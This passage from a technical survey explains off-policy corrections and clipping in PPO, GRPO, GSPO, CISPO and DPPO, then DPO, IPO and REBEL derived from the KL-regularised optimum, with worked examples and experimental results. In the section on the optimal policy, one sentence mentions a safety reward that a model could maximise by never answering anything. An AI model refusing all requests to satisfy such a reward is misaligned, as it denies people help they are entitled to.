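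In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) reduce the noise by weighting descriptions of actions instead of the actions themselves. Suppose the old policy recommends a particular thriller with probability 0.0001 and the new policy recommends it with probability 0.05. Inverse-propensity scoring gives a logged view of that film a weight of 500. If the old policy recommends thrillers 10% of the time and the new policy 20%, a weight based on genre is only 2. This introduces bias if viewers like some thrillers much more than others. A finer description reduces the bias but brings back the large weights. When no good description is available, *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes one from the intermediate outputs of a trained reward model.

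One could apply this to text by grouping responses with the same final answer. The weight would then require each group's total probability, which is infeasible to compute exactly for a language model and would have to be estimated from more samples. The language-model algorithms discussed here modify the ratio instead.

Aouali studies a modification of this kind for bandits, raising the ratio to a power β between 0 and 1. Setting β = 1 gives the exact correction, while β = 0 weights every sample equally. He also found that, on datasets with up to a million actions, weighted log-likelihood objectives beat more sophisticated estimators of a policy's value because they were easier to optimise, even though they don't estimate the value at all. A biased update may therefore be reasonable for a language model too.

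### One ratio per token

PPO and GRPO correct each token separately. Leaving clipping aside, their update is the average over μ of

Σₜ ρₜ · Aₜ · ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ),

where GRPO gives all tokens of a response the same advantage. The exact correction would multiply every term by w. Using ρₜ alone leaves out the ratios of the earlier tokens, which correct for how often the current policy would reach this partial response, and those of the later tokens, which correct for how it would continue.

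The omission can reverse the direction of an update. In the two-token example from earlier, a verifier rewards matching tokens, and the current policy starts with a 60% of the time. It then matches its first token half of the time after a and 75% of the time after b. Suppose that the sampler's policy was the same, except that it matched a first b only 25% of the time. The true gradient for the probability of starting with a is −0.25, because b now leads to more reward. The ratio of the first token is 1, so the token-level formula relies on the old continuations and gives

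0.6 × 0.5 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 × (−2.5) = +0.25.

The whole-response ratio triples the weight of bb and restores −0.25. A single update normally changes probabilities far less than this, so the error is usually much smaller.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues explain when one can neglect it. If each ratio is 1 + δₜ with a small δₜ, then

w = (1 + δ₁) × (1 + δ₂) × … ≈ 1 + Σₜ δₜ,

and differentiating the right-hand side gives the token-level update. For ten tokens with a ratio of 1.01, the approximation gives 1.10 and the exact product is 1.105. For 1,000 such tokens it gives 11 instead of 21,000. Token ratios are therefore an approximation to the bandit objective that holds only while the sampler's policy and the current one are close.

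Theoretical error bounds guarantee little for long responses. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate that the classical bound is 1,677 for 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, even though the reward can't exceed 1. Their own bounds are between 4 and 8 in their examples, which is still too high to guarantee anything at these settings.

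PPO's clipping also never limits a large ratio when the advantage is negative. That makes sense if the policy has really changed. But if rounding has changed the choice of experts, the sampler may give a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer 0.9, and a wrong response then produces an update 900 times too large. (The paper swaps the two probabilities, which would give a ratio of about 0.001, not the 900 it states.) Li, Liu and colleagues discard the whole response if the divergence at any token exceeds a limit. The drawback is that longer responses are more likely to be discarded. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, about 90% of 1,000-token responses survive, but only 37% of 10,000-token responses do.

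### One ratio per response

Group sequence policy optimisation, or GSPO, treats the response as the unit, as the bandit description suggests. Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue that a reward for the whole response calls for a correction of the whole response. To keep the ratio manageable, they take its root:

s = (π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/|y|).

Here s is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so 1,000 ratios of 1.01 give 1.01, whereas their product is about 21,000. GSPO multiplies the response's advantage by s and clips s the way PPO clips a token's ratio. If s has moved past the clipping limit in the direction the advantage favours, the whole response contributes nothing to the update.

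The root removes nearly all of the correction along with the noise. It is equivalent to raising the ratio to Aouali's power β with β = 1/|y|, which is 0.001 for a response of 1,000 tokens. In the experiments of Zheng, Liu and colleagues, clipping began when s fell below 0.9997 or rose above 1.0004, so the responses that GSPO keeps mostly have weights very close to 1. In practice, GSPO works like REINFORCE with a rule that excludes responses whose probability has changed too much. The rule is looser for longer responses. These limits allow the exact ratio to range from about 0.74 to 1.49 for a response of 1,000 tokens, and from about 0.05 to 55 for one of 10,000.

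On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and four updates per batch, GSPO reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO with the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. To train properly, GRPO also needed Routing Replay, which records the experts activated under the old policy and makes the trainer reuse them. GSPO did not need this, probably because a few jumps in token probabilities hardly affect the average over a long response. The Qwen team used GSPO for its Qwen3 models, and *Thomson* combines it with probabilities taken directly from the sampler.

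The theoretical case for GSPO is weaker than its results. Zheng, Liu and colleagues say that a token ratio can't correct anything because it rests on a single sample from each next-token distribution. But importance ratios need only be right on average, and a batch contains many tokens. The problem with token ratios is that they omit the ratios of the other tokens in the response, and GSPO's root discards most of that correction too. In the two-token example, GSPO gives +0.07, which is closer to the true −0.25 than the token-level result but still has the wrong sign. Five months later, the same team justified token ratios as an approximation and reported that clipping individual tokens worked decently.

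GSPO also keeps GRPO's division by response length. In that later work, adding this division to a plain policy gradient lowered performance, although training stayed stable.

### Clipping the weight instead of the update

The MiniMax team noticed that PPO often clipped words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which a model writes when it starts to reconsider its reasoning. The base model rarely wrote these words, so their probability ratios rose sharply after the first update on a batch, and clipping then excluded them from the remaining updates.

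The team's algorithm, clipped importance sampling policy optimisation or CISPO, limits the weight and keeps the token:

Σₜ min(ρₜ, c) · A · ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ),

where c is the cap, and the gradient does not pass through the ratio. If a token in a right response has become three times as likely and c is 2, the token counts twice, whereas PPO would ignore it. The cap introduces a bias, because the tokens that have gained the most probability count for less than they should. But it also means that CISPO never stops pushing, however far the policy has moved.

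In the team's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company kept the method for its next models. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Khatri and colleagues compared recent algorithms in 2025 and found that CISPO performed best after long training.

Lambert describes a related method for whole responses, tapered off-policy REINFORCE. It gives right responses a weight of 1 whatever their ratio, and limits the ratio of wrong ones to between 0 and 1. A wrong response therefore has less influence once the policy is less likely to write it than the older model was, which guards against pushing its probability down indefinitely.

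### Correcting for the sampler

Truncated importance sampling corrects for the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer by weighting each token by a capped probability ratio. When the model has not been updated since sampling, this weight is min(π_old/μ, c). Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested the correction with c = 5 on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, deliberately enlarging the mismatch by running the sampler in 8-bit precision and the trainer in 16-bit. With one update per batch, a plain policy gradient with this correction was the most stable method they tried, and training quickly collapsed without the correction.

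A fixed cap treats rare and common tokens differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the mismatch behaves like a shift in the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. A shift of 1 raises p from 0.001 to 0.0027, a ratio of 2.7, but from 0.9 to only 0.96, a ratio of 1.07. The paper therefore limits the shift, which amounts to a tighter cap for high-probability tokens. On three mixture-of-experts models, this gave the best average over five benchmarks among the methods compared.

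Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) show in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that mismatch and staleness call for different corrections. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on the Countdown arithmetic puzzles with two kinds of faulty sampler, a quantised one that stored the current weights as 8-bit numbers and a stale one that kept the initial weights throughout. Test accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after on-policy training.

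| Correction | Accuracy, quantised sampler (%) | Accuracy, stale sampler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Truncated token ratios | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Truncated ratios and centring | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient when responses are sampled from the current policy π, because ∇log π averages to zero over those samples. Over samples from the older model μ, the average points towards μ. An advantage that is the same for every next token should have no effect on average, but with samples from μ it pulls the policy towards μ if it is positive and pushes it away if it is negative. Centring removes this effect by subtracting the average of the gradient under μ at each position.

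Centring was enough for the quantised sampler because rounding errors stayed about the same size during training. Staleness, however, grows with every update, and the bias it causes in one update makes the next gap larger. Token ratios can interrupt this loop for a while, but on Qwen3-1.7B they stopped working at step 11, just as their effective sample size fell below half of the batch. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore send fresh weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below that threshold. The threshold may not apply to large systems, because their runs were short and used small models, and a sampler that goes 40 steps without an update is much staler than usual.

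Corrections that look sufficient can also fail later. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncating or masking ratios sometimes only postponed collapse, and proposes adjusting the learning rate during training instead. However, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares corrections with a system whose sampler and trainer agree exactly, and finds that truncating token ratios and rejecting whole responses can come close to it. Rejection still wastes the compute used to generate the discarded responses, some of which may be useful.

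### Limiting how much probability moves

The ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved when there are tens of thousands of possible tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although hardly any probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, nearly a fifth of the total probability has moved, but PPO does not clip the ratio because 0.81 is above its usual lower limit of 0.8.

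Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) uses total variation instead, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. Computing this for the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO measures only the change for the sampled token, |π(yₜ | sₜ) − μ(yₜ | sₜ)|. If this change exceeds a limit and the update would increase it, DPPO drops the token. Otherwise, it uses the full ratio as the weight. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well made little difference.

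The table applies each method to two responses of 1,000 tokens. In the right response, the probability of one rare token has risen from 0.001 to 0.003. In the wrong response, the probability of one common token has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80. All other probabilities are unchanged. Each cell gives the weight on the changed token, then the weight on each of the others. These weights have not been multiplied by the advantage, and they leave out any division by length.

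| Method | Right response, rare token up | Wrong response, common token down |
|---|---|---|
| Exact correction | 3 / 3 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| PPO and GRPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 / 1 | 0.81 / 1 |
| GSPO, limits 0.9997 and 1.0004 | 0 / 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| CISPO, cap 2 | 2 / 1 | 0.81 / 1 |
| DPPO, limit 0.1 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

DPPO alone keeps pushing the rare token at full strength and stops pushing the common one.

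To compare stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close. CISPO and an unclipped policy gradient with token ratios both collapsed as the gap between sampler and trainer widened. Versions of PPO and DPPO that measured their limits from the trainer's recalculation of the old policy, instead of from the sampler's own probabilities, also collapsed. Using the sampler's probabilities also avoids the recalculation, which they estimate takes about a quarter of the training compute.

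DPPO also learned faster than GRPO in larger experiments on mathematics and in two RLHF experiments with a reward model. Other papers have criticised its hard limit. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) objects that a token outside the limit gets no signal to move back inside it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for a budget that accumulates along the response and for stricter limits on early tokens, because changing them affects everything that follows. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) agrees that clipping mostly affects rare tokens, but replaces clipping with a penalty on the variance of the ratios.

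CISPO failed in these tests but worked for MiniMax, possibly because MiniMax had already repaired most of its sampler mismatch at the output layer, so the gap had less chance to grow. Qi and colleagues also found that truncating ratios made training collapse sooner, while Zheng, Lin and colleagues obtained stable runs with a cap of 5, which presumably affected few tokens. Nobody has yet compared all these methods on the same large model with the same sampler, and each algorithm performs best in the paper that proposes it.

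### When clipping matters

With one update per batch, and a sampler that computes the same probabilities as the trainer, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. With two updates, clipping can affect only the second. This helps explain why Ahmadian and colleagues could turn clipping off without harm, because they took two steps per batch on short responses.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues varied the number of updates on their mixture-of-experts model while keeping 1,024 responses in each. With one update, they needed no clipping. With two or four, training collapsed early if they removed either clipping or Routing Replay. Replaying the experts that the trainer had chosen under the old weights worked better with two updates, but with four or eight it was better to replay the sampler's choices, which distorts the policy more but also removes more of the mismatch.

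Clipping can matter even when it affects very few updates. Qi and colleagues started with their unstable, unclipped method and blocked updates only for tokens in wrong responses, and only where the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them prevented collapse. Blocking only those where the probability had fallen by at least 0.8 did not. They suggest that heavily penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability can damage what it has learned. The lost probability may also go to worse tokens, as it probably did when Hu and colleagues trained with rewards of 0 and −1.

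After Zheng, Lin and colleagues stabilised their runs, the runs with one update per batch reached similar peak scores to the runs with several. Reusing responses can therefore shorten training, but it did not produce a better model in these experiments.

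## Algorithms derived from the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem

Policy gradient methods improve a policy step by step, while another family of algorithms starts from the solution of the problem. When a whole response counts as one action, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula. Nobody can evaluate this formula for a language model, but it relates each policy to a reward function, and DPO and REBEL both use that relation to train a policy.

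### The best policy for a known reward

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all responses. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The terms π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) are positive but don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum Z, the normaliser, turns them into a probability distribution:

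π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique best policy and its score is β · log Z. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof, though the result is older than RLHF.

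Take three responses and β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.79. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, so its score is 1.03, which is the logarithm of Z. The reference policy would score 0.70. Always writing C would get the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39.

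A larger β keeps the optimum closer to the reference policy. With β = 10, the three probabilities are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. With β = 0.5, they are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, and with β = 0.1, the probability of response C is above 0.9999.

In an ordinary contextual bandit, the best policy picks the arm with the highest expected reward. In KL-regularised RLHF, the optimal policy is random, and Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) regard this as a major difference between the two problems in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They give the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximise by never answering anything.

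### Cancelling the normaliser

For a language model, Z is a sum over something like 10⁴⁵⁰ responses. It is also the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's responses, so one can estimate it from samples, but this works badly when good responses are rare. If a verifier accepts one reference response in a million and β is 0.05, the accepted responses contribute about 485 to Z and all the others together contribute about 1. A thousand samples will almost certainly contain no accepted response and give an estimate of 1.

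Rejection sampling can draw responses from π* and does not require Z. It draws responses from the reference policy until it keeps one, keeping each with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The expected number of attempts equals the coverage coefficient, which is 2.6 in the three-response example but almost a million in the verifier example. This sampling would have to be repeated every time someone used the model.

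A comparison of two responses avoids the problem. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The normaliser depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it drops out when we subtract one response's reward from another's:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β · log(π*(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)).

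For C and B in the example, the right-hand side is log(0.53/0.2) − log(0.29/0.3). With unrounded probabilities this equals 1, the difference between their rewards. Everything in this equation except π* is known or easy to compute.

### From reward differences to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the equation to human comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and replacing that difference with the right-hand side above gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices likely, by minimising the average of

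−log σ( β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ),

where y_w is the response that won the comparison, y_l is the one that lost, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the usual loss for training a reward model, except that β · log(π/π_ref) takes the place of the reward model's output. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward.

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a larger weight the more the implicit rewards favour the loser. Before training, all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5β. The weight falls to 0.12β when the winner's implicit reward is 2 higher than the loser's, and rises to 0.88β when it is 2 lower. Training without these weights could make the model produce nonsense.

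DPO training needs only the policy, the frozen reference policy and a file of comparisons, with no reward model, critic or sampling. Leaving out Z loses no generality, because adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. DPO in effect picks the constant that makes Z equal to 1. In policy-gradient terms, β · log Z(x) serves as a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues point out that PPO has to approximate such a term with a critic or leave the gradient noisy, whereas in DPO it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

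DPO outperformed PPO in the original DPO paper's experiments. On Reddit summaries with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, without further training, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in 36% of comparisons and PPO's did in 26%. In a test with a known reward, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO could use the true reward.

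PPO's weak results may partly reflect its tuning. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used someone else's PPO model and could not find a setting in which it beat the base model. When Xu and colleagues tuned PPO carefully a year later, it beat DPO. DPO still spread quickly because it was much easier to run. The developers of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, quoted in ICLR Blogposts, found DPO training stable at that size and saw large gains in open-ended conversation, but also longer responses and a marked loss of multilingual ability.

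### Comparisons that always go the same way

If people always prefer y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model can match their choices only if the difference in reward is infinite. The formula for π* then gives y′ a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that small datasets are likely to contain such unanimous preferences. If people prefer y 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three independent comparisons all favour it. If a pair appears in the dataset only once, the recorded preference is necessarily unanimous.

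A separate reward model gives some accidental protection, because it usually underfits and never outputs infinite rewards. DPO loses this protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the log-odds of winning, which can grow without limit, with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. The resulting method, identity preference optimisation or IPO, minimises the average of

( log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β) )².

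IPO's squared error gives the policy a finite target. With two responses that start out equally likely and one that always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1, while DPO pushes it towards 100% in both cases. In simulations with three responses, DPO also drove the probability of any response that never won to zero. The published tests use only such small problems, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how much this behaviour of DPO harms a language model, whose training would normally stop long before the probabilities reach 0 or 1.

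### REBEL

*REBEL* uses the same cancellation when scores are available instead of comparisons. Its algorithm, whose name stands for "regression to relative reward based RL", repeats four steps:

1. Draw two responses y and y′ to each prompt, at least one of them from the current policy π_t.
2. Score both responses.
3. Train the policy π so that (1/η) · [log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x))] comes as close as possible to r(x, y) − r(x, y′), measured by squared error.
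4. Make the result the new current policy.

Here η is a step size that plays the role of 1/β. DPO uses only which response won, while REBEL also uses by how much. REBEL measures changes from the current policy, while DPO measures them from a fixed reference policy.

If the training in step 3 were perfect, each round would give

π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · exp(η · r(x, y)) / Z(x),

which is the exact optimum with the current policy as reference. In the three-response example with η = 1, the first round gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the second gives 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. These are the optima for β = 1 and β = 0.5. Further rounds continue towards always writing C, unless the reward includes a KL penalty for leaving the original model.

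This update is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that measures the size of each step with a divergence chosen to suit the problem, here KL. Its shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses. For 10⁴⁵⁰ responses, that logarithm is about 1,040. Exact mirror descent assumes that the learner knows every response's reward, so this result is consistent with the much worse bounds for bandit algorithms that list the arms.

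The natural policy gradient makes the same kind of step affordable by approximation. It treats log(π/π_t) as a linear function of the change in the model's parameters, which turns step 3 of REBEL into ordinary linear regression. Solving that regression gives

change in θ = η · F⁻¹ · E[A(x, y) · ∇log π_t(y | x)],

the policy gradient multiplied by the inverse of a matrix F, the Fisher information matrix. (When F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse replaces it.) The matrix describes how strongly each combination of parameter changes alters the policy's distribution, so the update takes large steps where the distribution hardly moves and small steps where it moves a lot. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, is based on the same approximation. For 7 billion parameters, F has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. REBEL never computes it, and instead reduces the squared error with the same optimiser that people use for supervised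 training.

At the start of each round, the gradient of REBEL's loss points in the same direction as RLOO's with two responses, because each response's reward serves as the other's baseline. They differ once the policy has moved. If y scores one point higher than y′ and η is 1, REBEL raises the odds of y over y′ until they have grown by a factor of about 2.7, and lowers them if they rise further. PPO's clipping can set a response's gradient to zero, but it doesn't reverse an overshoot.

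### REBEL's experiments

*REBEL* compares the methods on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of three sizes. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones.

| | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| RLOO, two responses | – | – | 74.2 |
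| RLOO, four responses | – | – | 77.9 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

At the two smaller sizes, REBEL led PPO by about three points, with standard deviations of about 1.3 points across three runs. It also moved slightly further from the supervised model. At 2.8 billion parameters, its KL divergence was 29.0, compared with 27.2 for PPO. At 6.9 billion parameters, its lead over RLOO with four responses was 0.2 points, which is well within the noise, and the PPO and RLOO results at that size come from other papers. PPO's score of 77.6 is ten points above the 67.6 that Ahmadian and colleagues reported for the same task and model size. The judging may have differed, but a gap that large adds to the doubts about their PPO baseline.

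REBEL's advantage in time and memory is more reliable. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it needed less of both than PPO or four-response RLOO, and about as much as two-response RLOO.

A test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct isolates the value of knowing how much better one response is than another, rather than only which is better. The team drew five responses to each prompt, took the best and worst according to a reward model, and trained on the same pairs with DPO and with REBEL. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 44.9% with DPO and 48.3% with REBEL. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 34.0 and REBEL 34.5. Two further rounds of REBEL hardly changed the AlpacaEval 2 win rate and lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.0, which the team attributes to overfitting.

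### Responses that the dataset leaves out

DPO and IPO usually train offline, on a fixed set of comparisons. Suppose the comparisons in the three-response example cover only A and B. With unlimited data, DPO then determines only that B should be 1.63 times as likely as A. The true optimum, with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 for A, B and C, meets this condition, but so do 0.38, 0.62 and 0, and so does a policy that writes C 99% of the time and keeps the same ratio between A and B. The loss is the same for all three policies, so the probability of C depends on how the network generalises.

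IPO has the same gap. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a policy can minimise IPO's loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference policy. Both methods are derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but their losses limit divergence from the reference policy only on responses in the dataset.

The same comparisons would give a reward model just as little information about C. But when PPO or RLOO trains a policy on that reward model, the KL penalty applies to responses the policy has just generated. If C became much more common, it would appear in these samples and be penalised. With an estimated reward of 0 for C, the optimal policy would have probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. It would miss the best response, but it would not drift without limit towards an unknown one.

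The guarantee for REBEL shows the cost of poor data more precisely. After T rounds, at least one of its policies trails any chosen comparison policy by at most an amount of the order of

√(1/T) + √(C · ε),

where ε is the average squared error of the regression in step 3. The coefficient C is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability for a response and that of the distribution that supplies y′. If the best policy writes some response a million times as often as that distribution does, the regression has to be a million times as accurate to give the same guarantee.

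### What fresh samples add

Sampling new responses clearly helps if people judge them, because the judgements are new information. A frozen reward model adds no new information when it scores them, so ICLR Blogposts considers RLHF and DPO equivalent in this respect.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, formalises this argument as a theorem. It proves that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policies if reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards, the model can represent the best policies, and the optimisation is perfect. The paper also reports experiments in which the two methods arrive at different policies.

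Every run used the DPO loss on the Reddit summarisation task. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. Online DPO first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model. It then drew 25 responses to each prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as winner and loser. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and the table shows how often it preferred the model's.

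| | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Offline DPO and online DPO from the supervised model took the same number of gradient steps, so extra training doesn't explain the difference of about six points.

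The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network needs fewer comparisons to learn a good reward model than to learn a good policy directly. Training the policy on that reward model then restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The human comparisons contain the same information either way, but the two-stage method needs fewer of them to find a good policy.

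Several results support this. When choosing the best of up to 25 responses from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion. If the explanation is right, online training should also stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, a far smaller gain than before. When the reward was ROUGE-L overlap with a hidden reference summary, online DPO brought no gain, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 offline.

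The results of both tests have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. A reward model that isn't given the hidden summary may be inaccurate, and sampling more responses wouldn't fix this. The paper presents evidence against five rival explanations, including better regularisation and easier optimisation, but doesn't claim to rule them out entirely. Coverage and the simplicity of judging could both contribute.

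The paper calls the two-word task "bandit-like" because it uses the term "contextual bandit" only for single-token responses. In the usual bandit description, a full summary is also a single action, so that description alone isn't enough to predict whether online training will help.

### Theory of KL-regularised bandits

Xiong and colleagues gave an early analysis of RLHF as a contextual bandit with a KL penalty. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, ordinary offline training is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the comparisons cover the whole space of prompts and responses, which is infeasible for text.

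For a fixed dataset, they recommend pessimism, which means estimating each reward, subtracting a margin for uncertainty, and optimising the result. This is the reverse of an upper confidence bound, which adds the margin. A response missing from the data therefore gets a low estimate. The learner may miss the best response, but it avoids choosing one for which it has no evidence.

If people can judge new responses, the learner should explore. Xiong and colleagues alternate between training the policy and collecting comparisons in large batches. One response in each pair comes from the main policy and the other from a variant chosen to make the comparison informative. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with iterative DPO, a practical version of this method, won 34.79% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

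Later theory uses the KL penalty to get better guarantees. The formula at the start of this section implies that a policy π falls short of the optimum by β · KL(π ‖ π*). For small errors in the estimated reward, this shortfall grows with the square of the error. If we estimate C's reward as 1.9 instead of 2 in the example and compute the best policy for that estimate, the shortfall is 0.00125. With an estimate of 1.8, it is 0.0050, four times as much. Without the penalty, a learner that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can fall short by an amount proportional to the error.

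The difference accumulates over a long run. After n samples, the error of an average is typically about 1/√n. Without the penalty, the losses therefore add up like 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …, which reaches about 2,000 after a million rounds, while with the penalty they add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches about 14. These figures leave out constants, which can be large. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) studies the possibility of such faster rates, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 result of logarithmic regret for online learning.

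It also cites a 2025 paper by Wu, Shi and colleagues whose title states that greedy sampling, which adds no deliberate exploration, is provably efficient for RLHF. This is compatible with the proof by Xie and colleagues that passive exploration can fail with two arms, because a KL-regularised optimum never reduces a response's probability to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward estimate gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. For β = 1 this factor is 37%, so the policy keeps sampling every response that the reference policy samples. For β = 0.01 it is about 10⁻⁴³, so a response with a low estimated reward may never appear again. Favourable growth over many rounds therefore doesn't rule out a very long wait before learning begins.

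### The optimum as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and dividing by a normaliser. The formula for π* has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds a response acceptable, and β is 1, then π* is the reference policy conditioned on the reader accepting the response. Setting β to 0.5 counts the same evidence twice, as two exact rounds of REBEL do.

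Since J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), maximising the RLHF objective means finding the policy closest to this posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference. In reinforcement learning this view is known as control as inference, and Rafailov and colleagues use it to analyse the instability of PPO. This view also gives the KL penalty a more principled role than guarding against bad reward models. Given a prior over text and some evidence about which texts are good, the penalty makes the optimal policy a posterior.

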